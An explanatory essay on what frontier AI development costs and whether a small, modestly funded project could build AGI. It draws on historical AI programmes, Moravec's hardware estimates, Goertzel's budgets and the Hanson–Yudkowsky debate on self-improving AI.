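# What it costs to develop frontier AI, and whether a small project could reach AGI

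## What is counted as the cost of building AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do. Since the 1950s, some researchers have believed that a few able people with modest funds could build one. The companies that make today's most capable systems spend far more. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. If a small project could build AGI, many more groups could do so than the handful that regulators now watch.

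The dispute is hard to follow because people use "cost" for several different sums. Two figures for the same model in the same year can differ by a factor of eighty, depending on what is included. People use "reaching AGI" almost as loosely, for at least four different achievements.

### AGI, compute and the frontier

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this in a table of rival definitions, most of which it rejects. It objects that Hassabis uses human abilities as the measure of generality and leaves out physical tasks such as walking. It also argues that a definition hardly counts as one if nobody can measure it.

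Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a measurable definition in *A Definition of AGI*. They define an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its skills, and they check this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. The systems of 2025 did not pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes the failure to the requirement of parity across the whole range of abilities, because the systems were strong in fields that reward knowledge but weak in more basic functions, especially storing long-term memories.

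The cost of building AGI depends on how it is defined, because the definition determines when the work is finished. Automating only office tasks is a nearer goal, and presumably a cheaper one, than matching an educated adult on every test. A cheap system that beats experts at one kind of problem does not meet the demanding standard of "nearly all intellectual work."

Compute is the computing work that goes into training, testing or running a model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is the speed of a chip.) Training, the stage at which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit data, takes most of its FLOP from specialised chips that developers buy or rent by the hour. To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

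cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of chip × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu estimate it at 15 to 35 per cent for the main part of training, on a chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They estimate that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour.

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best model is among the most capable in the world at the time. A company can therefore lose that status without its models getting worse, simply because others improve. Lawmakers want a fixed threshold, and have tried to define one by training operations, compute cost or revenue. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the term "frontier developer" to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations.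 The count includes later fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, but the definition does not mention the experiments that led up to the run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. An earlier California bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, would from 2027 have covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million at the average cloud price on the day training began. New York's RAISE Act also initially used compute cost, but lawmakers agreed to replace it with a $500 million revenue test, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

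Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $120 million under Denain and Wu's most favourable assumptions for the developer (about 80 million chip-hours) and about $560 million under their least favourable (187 million chip-hours). Lower-precision arithmetic, which lets the same chip work faster, would cut the lower figure to roughly $80 million, and newer chips may cut it further.

### Five sums for one model

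Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of chips in January and expects them to last four years. It uses them for three months on the final training run, which produces the released model, and for the other nine months on experiments. Over the year the developer pays $200 million in salaries and earns $150 million from customers. It also signs a $5 billion contract for computing capacity in later years, with no payment due yet. This example omits electricity and buildings to keep the arithmetic short.

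| Sum | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | The share of the chips' price that falls on the run itself | $1 billion ÷ 4 years × ¼ year = about $63 million |
| Yearly development spending | A year's share of the chips, for experiments as well as the final run, plus staff and data | $250 million + $200 million = $450 million |
| Capital expenditure | Money paid for assets that last several years | $1 billion |
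| Purchase commitments | Contracts to pay for future capacity | $5 billion |
| Investors' money used up | Cash paid out, less cash from customers | $1 billion + $200 million − $150 million = $1.05 billion |

The $63 million is an amortised cost, which charges the run only for the time it occupied the chips. The gap between amortised cost and the price of the chips is just as wide in real cases. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, on hardware that cost $800 million to acquire. The amortised figure also depends on the accounting rule. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value as better ones arrive, at about 28 per cent in the first year, and by their formula the run in the example costs $81 million. Judging by their average across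 models, pricing the run at public cloud rents would give a figure about twice as large. The cost that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V3 model also covered only the final run, not the research that preceded it.

Yearly development spending includes that research, which is usually the larger part. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares, the figures were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The invented developer's figure is 25 per cent, so it spends a smaller share on experiments than any of the three. Cottier and colleagues put the total compute for developing a model at only 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. They count what went into one particular model, while Denain and Wu count everything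 a company's researchers ran in a year, including basic research and models that were never released. Denain and Wu also count dollars rather than operations, and experiments get fewer operations per dollar because the chips are idle more often.

The cost should also include salaries. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely, research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development cost, counting shares given to employees. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to accounts reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, well above the $5 billion estimate for compute.

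Capital expenditure can understate or overstate what a company spends on developing AI. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024, so counting only chip purchases would have missed billions of dollars of rented compute. Google and Meta buy chips on an enormous scale, but they use many of them to serve cloud customers or to select the posts and advertisements people see. As a first guess, Epoch AI assigns about half of each parent company's compute to its AI laboratory.

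A commitment is a promise to spend money in later years, and some commitments are firmer than others. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) explain in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that a buyer can cancel some contracts with 90 days' notice but must pay others in full even if the capacity goes unused. Commitments can also be much larger than current spending. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had more than $587 billion of future obligations in June 2026, compared with $8.95 billion of computing expense in the preceding half-year, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*. A commitment becomes ordinary spending as the capacity arrives, so adding the contract to the spending of later years counts the same money twice. Some of the capacity will also be used to serve customers, which is not part of the cost of building a model.

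Investors' money used up is the least familiar of the five sums, and it can change sharply from year to year. The invented developer uses up $1.05 billion in its first year, but its accounts would show a loss of only $300 million, because accountants spread the price of the chips over four years. In the second year, with the same salaries and sales and no new chips, it uses up $50 million and again reports a loss of $300 million. After four years, both totals are $1.2 billion. With sales of $2 billion a year, the developer would need nothing from investors but would still be spending $450 million a year on development. The gap between reported losses and cash used can be even larger. According to prospectus figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had used up about $9.4 billion of all the capital it had raised by June 2026, but it reported a loss of more than $80 billion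 for the last six months alone, most of it from revaluing notes that investors can exchange for shares.

### Four versions of the small-project claim

A small project here means one whose total spending stays below about $100 million. The developer in the example counts as small only if its final run is the only cost included; every other total is above the limit. The claim that a small project can reach AGI also depends on what "reach" means.

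The strongest version of the claim is that a small project could build AGI before anyone else has shown that it is possible. Supporting it would require cases where an important general capability first appeared in a project with a small total budget. Cheap copies of existing models don't qualify. The heavy spending on experiments seems to count against the claim, since it suggests that finding out what works is the expensive part. A defender can reply that most of those experiments test wrong ideas, and that a group with the right idea would skip them. The disagreement depends on how much compute it takes to recognise a right idea. A small group can find good methods if small tests are enough to identify them, but if many methods look equally good until they are tested at large scale, somebody has to pay for the large tests.

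There is much better evidence for catching up, meaning reaching a capability that someone else has already shown. Denain and Wu write that a follower can save money by reading publications, hearing rumours, training on a leading model's output, studying that model's behaviour, or learning that the capability is possible. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help it catch up. If these shortcuts let followers skip experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

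Neither follower was a small project. In one year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, excluding salaries. Each total covers several models, so one model might have cost less than $100 million. But a headline figure covering only the final training runs would have been roughly $30 million for each company that year. A follower's budget also excludes what the leader spent discovering what worked.

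A different claim is that a small team can build AGI if somebody gives it a great deal of compute. Past projects offer some support for this. Cottier and colleagues count 25 reported contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4, and they assume that a typical contributor gave about a fifth of a full-time year. By that estimate, GPT-4 took the equivalent of about 57 full-time people, which is few for a project that used $800 million of hardware. Teams are not always this small, since Google's Gemini Ultra listed 941 contributors. But a small team with billions of dollars behind it is not a small project, and its success would be little evidence of what someone could do with $50 million.

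The last version is that a finished AGI might run on cheap hardware. Epoch AI reports that open models, which anyone can download, match frontier capabilities in less than a year, and that some of them run on a personal computer. This is good evidence that running a capable model can become cheap, and that others can catch up with the frontier, but it doesn't measure the cost of building the first such model. A developer trains a model once and can then copy it at almost no expense, so using a copy can become very cheap while training the original remains expensive.

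### The middle stage

Costs also depend on the stage at which they are measured. In the middle stage, AI systems are general and sell widely, but people still direct most of the research. Before this stage, developers relied almost entirely on grants, patrons or profits from other businesses. During it, customers can pay for much of the work, so development spending can far exceed the amount of investors' money used up. Afterward, AI systems would direct most of the research themselves, and the price of an experiment or a researcher's year might change in ways that cannot be predicted from today's accounts.

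These limits are specific to this reference. Another writer could start the period with the first commercial language models or with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and could dispute when a person has stopped "directing" research that machines carry out. Whichever of these dates is used, the people who first estimated the cost of AGI did so long before the middle stage began, when they had no product to sell and no earlier model to copy.

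## Early programmes and their budgets, 1956 to 2000

In August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to study what they called "artificial intelligence". They wanted ten people to work on it for two months the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) budgeted for six salaries of $1,200, two of $700 for graduate students, $2,400 for travel and rent, and $2,000 for secretarial work, further travel and contingencies. These items add up to $13,000, so the total seems to contain an error. They budgeted nothing for a computer and expected Bell Laboratories and IBM to keep paying their own employees.

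The foundation awarded $7,500, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of charitable donors. Even the full request was tiny compared with US government investment in computing, which had already reached $15 million to $20 million a year by 1950, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

The proposers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves, but for that summer they expected only "a significant advance" on at least one of these. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four, was more cautious in his part of the proposal. He thought researchers would probably succeed eventually, either by copying the brain or by writing programs for problems that need originality,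 but he could not tell how many "years or generations" this would take.

In the proposal, McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If they were right, AI would cost little more than the salaries of some clever people, and a small project could afford it.

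The summer was less structured than planned. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *John McCarthy* (2024) calls it a "rolling workshop". In the early 1960s McCarthy, the proposal's lead author, began a longer and better-funded effort by founding an AI laboratory at Stanford University. Its aim, which the roboticist Hans Moravec called "then-plausible", was to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes Moravec's description and suggests that one reason for the optimism was that some early researchers believed a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought.

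The Pentagon paid for much of the work. In their *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project*, McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues (1969) asked for $1,975,859 for eighteen months, including a related project on chemical analysis. The laboratory did not build its intelligent machine, and a decade at that rate would have cost about $13 million, or roughly $110 million today, which is close to the limit for a small project.

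McCarthy later gave a much higher figure, half as a joke. The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011) quotes him as saying that a thinking machine would take "1.8 Einsteins" and a tenth of the resources of the Manhattan Project. Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* dates the remark to 1978 and lists 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, so the two versions come to nearly $4 billion and about $11 billion in today's money. They differ too much for the remark to be useful as an estimate, but it shows that McCarthy no longer expected the work to be cheap. He still thought it needed new ideas as well as money.

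### Three larger programmes

In the 1980s two governments spent on a much larger scale. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Its research institute, ICOT, chose logic programming as the basis for a new kind of computer, according to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*. In logic programming, people write down facts and rules, and the machine works out what follows from them. For example, if it is told that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, and is given a rule defining grandparents, it can conclude that Anna is Carl's grandmother. ICOT wanted many processors to draw such inferences simultaneously from large stores of knowledge. The planners also hoped operating systems would find out what a user wanted and then do it, according to San José State University.

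The Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion and employed about 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). Ishikawa converts the total to $416.54 million, or about $42 million a year. The encyclopaedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* gives a total of just under ¥57 billion up to 1994, but converts it to only about $320 million. The dollar totals differ because the yen roughly doubled in value against the dollar while the project ran. According to the same article, yearly spending was less than 1 per cent of the electronics and communications equipment industry's research and development spending.

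ICOT's engineers built working parallel machines, but by June 1992 the New York Times was describing the project as "fizzling to a close". Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led it, acknowledged that it had not reached its grand goals. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) defend it in *Japan's technology policy*, arguing that critics were wrong to look for commercial products because the government had paid for basic research. *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, a favourable evaluation, concludes that the project's main effect abroad was on how other governments organised their own research. Both defences may be fair, but neither depends on the project having built a machine that could find out what its user wanted.

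The American programme was larger. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent over $1 billion, or about $100 million a year, on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Many companies and university groups shared the work. The planners envisioned a machine that would run ten billion instructions a second to "see, hear, speak, and think like a human" (Roland and Shiman 2002, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative*). By the late 1980s it was clear that the programme would fall short.

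DARPA spent a good part of the billion dollars on new chip materials, new computer designs and three military applications. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* lists the applications as robotic vehicles for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy. DARPA was under pressure to show that its spending had near-term military value, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The programme is therefore a poor test of what $1 billion spent entirely on general intelligence could have done.

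Cyc is a better test of a single idea. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, had written programs that made discoveries in mathematics but then stopped making them. He concluded that they lacked common sense, the many facts that nobody bothers to write down, such as that people who sit next to each other at work probably know each other. In 1984 he started Cyc, in which people would enter this knowledge by hand until the program had enough of it to learn the rest by reading. Two years later he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice as much.

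The estimate of labour was about right, since the project had used about 2,000 person-years by 2017. By then Cyc held some 24.5 million rules and assertions, roughly a hundred times the number Lenat had first thought necessary, and people still had to supply its knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that when Cyc reached the market, Cyc's staff interviewed each customer's experts and read the customer's documents before the system could help. The system did spot a possible case of insider dealing from an old organisational chart that placed two people next to each other.

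Cyc's figures suggest why more money did not help. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a hundred person-years had produced about a million hand-written axioms, or 10,000 per person-year. The later totals imply about 12,000 per person-year between then and 2017. The two counts may not define an entry the same way, but they do not suggest that entries took much less labour as the knowledge base grew, although Lenat had expected the work to speed up sharply once the program could learn for itself.

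The table gives these sums in today's dollars, adjusted using US consumer prices and heavily rounded. Cyc's total is one published estimate, and the figures for Dartmouth and Stanford are amounts requested.

| Programme | Dollars of the time | Today's dollars | Today's dollars per year | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth, summer 1956 | $13,500 | $165,000 | one summer only | 10 planned |
| Stanford, 18 months from January 1970 | $2 million | $17 million | $11 million | no total given |
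| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | $417 million | $0.9–1 billion | $90–100 million | about 100 engineers |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | $1 billion | $2.8 billion | $280 million | many firms and universities |
| Cyc, 1984–2017 | $200 million | $300–400 million | about $10 million | about 60 on average |

Strategic Computing cost about three-quarters of the tenth of a Manhattan Project that McCarthy had asked for in one version of his remark.

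### Moravec's hardware argument

Hans Moravec, who had worked in McCarthy's laboratory, thought all these programmes lacked computing power, which he measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He writes in *Rise of the Robots* that the computers readily available to robotics researchers ran at about 1 MIPS through the 1970s and 1980s. Chips kept improving, but researchers got cheaper machines rather than faster ones. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that a 1 MIPS machine cost a million dollars in the 1970s and tens of thousands by the mid-1980s.

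To find out how far this was from a brain, he started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job. The calculation is in a chapter that Moravec (1998) put online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it does this about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. This gives:

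retina = 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

brain = 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

By this reckoning, an AI researcher in 1985 had a thousandth of the computing power of a retina. DARPA's planned machine would have matched ten retinas, or one ten-thousandth of a brain. None of the programmes could have afforded enough computers to match a whole brain. At $50,000 per MIPS, a plausible price for the mid-1980s, those computers would have cost $5 trillion. DARPA's entire $1 billion would have bought the computing power of 20 retinas.

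The last multiplication is the weak step because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size as the retina does. Moravec called the extrapolation risky. His earlier estimate, which scaled up by the number of neurons, was only 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the later figure. From that estimate and the falling price of computing, he predicted that a $10,000 computer would match a brain by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) still expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

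Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. The rented chip in Denain and Wu's cost formula has a peak speed about ten times his larger figure. The chip's speed is measured in arithmetic operations and Moravec's figure in instructions, but this difference is unlikely to change the conclusion. His figure covers the speed needed to run a mind but not the compute needed to train one, which forecasters after 2020 tried to add.

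Some evidence suggests that weak computers held AI back. DARPA's AI researchers complained in the early 1980s that they could not get cheap computing power, according to Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*. Research computers reached 100 MIPS in the mid-1990s, and robots then began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed. Yet Moravec estimated that 100 MIPS is only a tenth of the computing power needed to match a retina. If a program can drive a car with so little computing power, good programming can replace a great deal of hardware, as McCarthy and colleagues had supposed in 1955. Cyc is also evidence against a purely hardware explanation, because people still had to enter its knowledge by hand even as computers became hundreds of times faster during the project.

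Projects with modest budgets failed in this period, and so did projects with large budgets when they spent the money on methods that did not improve with more funding. These failures don't prove that AGI needs billions, because no budget would have been enough without the right ideas.

Researchers already had part of the right idea in 1955. Their proposal listed "neuron nets" among its topics, and neural networks, much enlarged and trained by better methods, later came to dominate the field. Minsky had already built a small neural-network learning machine. Rochester had simulated nerve nets on IBM's computers, and he judged that too little was known about how neurons solve problems for the approach "to work quite yet". With the machines he had, he could hardly have told a promising method from a dead end. By 1999 a $1,600 laptop could run more than 500 MIPS, so a small group could try far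 more on its own.

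## Plans to build AGI with a small team, 2000 to 2014

From 1998 to 2001, a company called Webmind had a team of 45 working on AGI. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher who worked with that team, had been refining a design for a thinking machine since about 1996, and he continued after Webmind ran out of money. His next company, Novamente, paid for some of the work by building applications for customers. By 2008 he was developing OpenCog, an open-source framework that volunteers could help write. Some of the money for it came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity devoted to the prospect of superhuman AI, whose best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky.

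In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky wrote that with $100 million a year he would have a reasonable chance of bringing about the Singularity by 2005. The Singularity here means the point at which machines smarter than people take over the work of making machines smarter. He later disavowed many of his writings from that time.

Goertzel asked for much less. In 2008 he wrote that $10 million a year for a decade would be "ample", and that $1.5 million a year might be enough if the team was careful and not too unlucky. He thought volunteers might build AGI with no funding, though he expected that to be particularly difficult. In 2010 he estimated the cost of a team position by position. His undated *FAQ about AGI, Singularity, Etc* gives a far higher price for the finished machine than for an early prototype.

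| Date | Who | Yearly sum | Staff | Duration | Promised result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Yudkowsky | $100 million | not given | until 2005 | a reasonable chance of the Singularity |
| 2008 | Goertzel, "ample" budget | $10 million | not given | 10 years | a fairly certain verdict on whether his design can reach human level |
| 2008 | Goertzel, minimum | $1.5 million | not given | 3 years at best | "amazing results" |
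| 2010 | Goertzel, in the United States | $5 million | 33 | 5 years | an "AGI toddler" |
| 2010 | Goertzel, in a cheaper country | $2–2.6 million | about 33 | 5 years | an "AGI toddler" |
| Undated | Goertzel, prototype | a few million in total | not given | 3–5 years | an early robot toddler that would attract more money |
| Undated | Goertzel, full project | hundreds of millions in total | not given | 3–5 years | AGI at the level of a human adult |

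The small budgets did not cover the full development of AGI. Goertzel's $10 million a year would have paid for a fair test of his design, which could have failed. The toddler of the 2010 plan was a robot or animated character that could respond sensibly when asked to build something surprising out of blocks, and Goertzel meant to teach it, study it and build on it. He thought the step from toddler to scientist might not take a great deal longer, but the 2010 budget left that step out. When he priced an adult mind on a fast schedule, he estimated hundreds of millions of dollars, well above the $100 million limit for a small project. A small project could reach his full goal only by going slowly, and its total cost would then depend as much on the schedule as on the yearly budget. He said in 2008 that he would consider the work roughly as worthwhile if it took five times as long as he expected.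 An overrun of that size would raise the cost of the 2010 plan from $25 million to $125 million.

### Why so little seemed enough

Goertzel's 2010 budget reflected where he thought the difficulty lay, with ten programmers for the AI itself, five to make OpenCog run efficiently on many machines, five for robotics and five for a virtual world. A system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to maintain the documentation brought the total to 30. Goertzel and his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin would coordinate the work, and a business manager would deal with the outside world. At $130,000 each, the 33 people would cost about $4.3 million a year, leaving about $700,000 for computers and an office.

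This budget hardly lists research as a separate item because Goertzel believed that he and his colleagues had already done most of it. They had just finished a 900-page book on their design, CogPrime, and he estimated that they had written about 40 per cent of the software. CogPrime stored some knowledge in a network of items and relationships that a person could read. Other structures would form as the system developed and might have no simple human label. He compared several remaining problems to doctoral theses, but he trusted his sense of which ones a good team could solve.

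Goertzel argued that the whole system should reach human-level intelligence if all the parts worked roughly as he expected, and that each part very probably would work, given existing computer science. Even if the first claim is right, a high chance of success for each part does not make it likely that all of them will work. If ten parts each have an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is only 35 per cent. With twenty parts it is 12 per cent. Goertzel admitted that he had no proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind his dates.

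The first premise was also hard to test cheaply. Goertzel warned that building 40 per cent of a brain would not produce 40 per cent of its abilities, and said Novamente had chosen which parts to write based on what its customers needed. This may explain why the existing software did so little, and it also means that a donor could not judge the design from the part already built. Goertzel knew several rich people who were willing in principle to pay, but he concluded that only a spectacular demonstration would convince them. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem, though he thought his limited existing funding might pay for a virtual toddler impressive enough to persuade them.

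Webmind is a partial test of the 2010 plan. If its team stayed at 45 people for three years, it did about 135 person-years of work, compared with 165 in the plan. Goertzel counted this as useful prototyping and said that much of what he learned was what not to do. A sceptic would say that he had already tried one project of about the right size, and that it had shown the design wasn't finished. Goertzel could fairly answer that the 2010 design had benefited from another decade of thought. Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, is a less encouraging comparison, since even 2,000 person-years of work did not finish it.

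Goertzel budgeted little for computers because he thought the hardware of 2010 was good enough. Spending the whole $700,000 on renting chips of the kind in Denain and Wu's formula, at $2 an hour and 25 per cent utilisation, would buy about 3 × 10²³ FLOP a year. That is roughly one three-hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and chips in 2010 were far slower. His team therefore could not have switched to training one enormous neural network, the method that later worked best. CogPrime did not depend on that method, so his budget was not necessarily too small for his own plan.

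### What became of OpenCog

Goertzel received a fraction of the money he had asked for. In 2010 he expected enough to employ a handful of people full-time for two years, and this became a project in Hong Kong. If the handful was five people, that would make ten person-years, about 6 per cent of the plan. Also in 2010, graduate students at Xiamen University were using OpenCog to control robots, and Novamente paid for occasional improvements.

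OpenCog's public roadmap nevertheless listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" for 2019 to 2021. A sceptic on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, called this an extraordinary claim. One of the Hong Kong developers replied that the design needed no major conceptual breakthrough. He thought it unlikely to take more than 20 years, given adequate funding. OpenCog had not produced a human-level system by the end of 2021.

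How much this failure counts against the idea of cheap AGI depends on how one treats the condition about funding. As far as Goertzel could recall, he had always said what his work could achieve with enough money, and by his own standard it never had enough. The original claim was that AGI needs little money, but its defence came to be that even this money was missing. Nobody can refute such a forecast until somebody provides the funding, so OpenCog's record is weaker evidence against small projects than it looks, though it is not evidence for them either.

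His FAQ forecasts human-level AGI between 2020 and 2035 even without a massive infusion of funds, which makes this forecast easier to check. At a conference in Prague in 2018, he said AGI was less than ten years away and that the field already had the core algorithms and only needed to connect them differently. Asked there for an exact date, he chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and said he would delay AGI until then to have a great party. Robitzski reports both answers in *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* and warns that some replies in that round were jokes.

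As of October 2026, the birthday is two months away and the serious forecast has almost two years left. Goertzel's dates look less eccentric now than they did in 2010, when he complained that a typical university expert would tell a donor that human-level AI was centuries off. But the progress since then has come mostly from very large neural networks and companies that spend billions of dollars, so he could be right about when AGI arrives and still have underestimated its cost.

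### Can one project outrun the world?

Goertzel's budgets assumed that a small team could build every important part of a mind. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated a more general form of that assumption in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself. Neither was trying to estimate a budget, but their disagreement matters for cost. A few people might have the necessary insights if AGI needs only a few, but if it is an accumulation of many separate abilities, somebody has to pay for them or get them from others.

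Hanson noted that people use some tools to improve others, and that occasionally a set of tools improves itself in a tight circle. He thought at most three such bursts of improvement in history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He then asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering UberTool, a company that wants to spend millions of dollars on a set of mutually improving tools. UberTool would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

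The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, shared text editing and video conferencing, years before most people had heard of them. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

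Hanson argued that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that seeing modern software on a visit to the future would have helped him much. A small team can have the main idea decades early and still lack nearly everything that makes the idea useful. If that was true of Engelbart, Hanson saw no reason to expect more from a small team with an AI.

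Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the important difference, which he called recursivity: the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better mouse helps an engineer a little, but it doesn't change the engineer's brain, which does most of the designing. An AI that improves AI design changes the designer itself. Yudkowsky believed that recursivity and the self-reinforcing advantage it brings explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He also expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart had shared with fellow scientists, so a leader's discoveries would spread more slowly. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should gain more from earlier successes than human teams with tools do.

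A simple piece of mathematics shows what they disagreed about. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, sets it out in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). Let I be the intelligence of AI systems and t the time in years:

people design the AI: dI/dt = c, so I grows in a straight line

the AI designs itself: dI/dt = kI, so I grows exponentially

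The second case eventually wins, but how soon depends on the constants. Suppose the rest of the world starts with one unit of ability and adds ten a year, while a small project starts with one unit and its AI improves itself at a rate of 5 per cent a year. The small project needs about 146 years to catch up. At 50 per cent a year, it needs just over nine. Yudkowsky expected something like the high rate and Hanson something like the low one, and the equation does not show who is right. It also favours the small project by assuming that the rest of the world never uses AI to speed up its own work.

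The other disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky held that the design differences between a dull person and Einstein are tiny compared with the range of possible minds. He attributed most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees to the human brain's better algorithms rather than to its being four times as large. On this view, a project that finds the right algorithm gets a very wide range of abilities from it. Hanson, who had been an AI researcher for nine years, wrote in a later essay quoted by Tomasik that he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He thought most big systems depended on getting many details right. In his view, an AI could learn much better than its rivals only by being better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small project to achieve. He named one of his posts in the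 debate "I Heart Cyc", after the project that had gone furthest in collecting the details by hand.

Anders Sandberg, another researcher who wrote about the future of AI, argued that people have to specialise as knowledge grows, so a project that needs many specialities has to hire enough specialists to cover them and cannot stay small.

In 2016 Yudkowsky cited two programs from the AI company DeepMind as new evidence. The first learned dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without help from experts in the games. The second, AlphaGo, overtook rival Go programs without buying or borrowing most of their refinements. Tomasik accepts that a new general method can make many specialised ones obsolete at once, but he thinks this is unusually easy in games because their worlds are simple. The Atari program also fell short of human players at Ms. Pac-Man and scored nothing at Montezuma's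 Revenge, where the player must explore for a long time before earning a reward. Later researchers raised that score by adding a form of curiosity, and Tomasik counts this addition as the kind of small fix that Hanson had described.

Language models have since provided a test of these premises on tasks much messier than a game, and the results support Yudkowsky's belief in general methods. One model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law or medicine, and its developer did not assemble it from separate modules bought from other companies. Hanson's remark about hundreds of kinds of learning looks wrong in this respect, because one training method has produced most of these abilities together.

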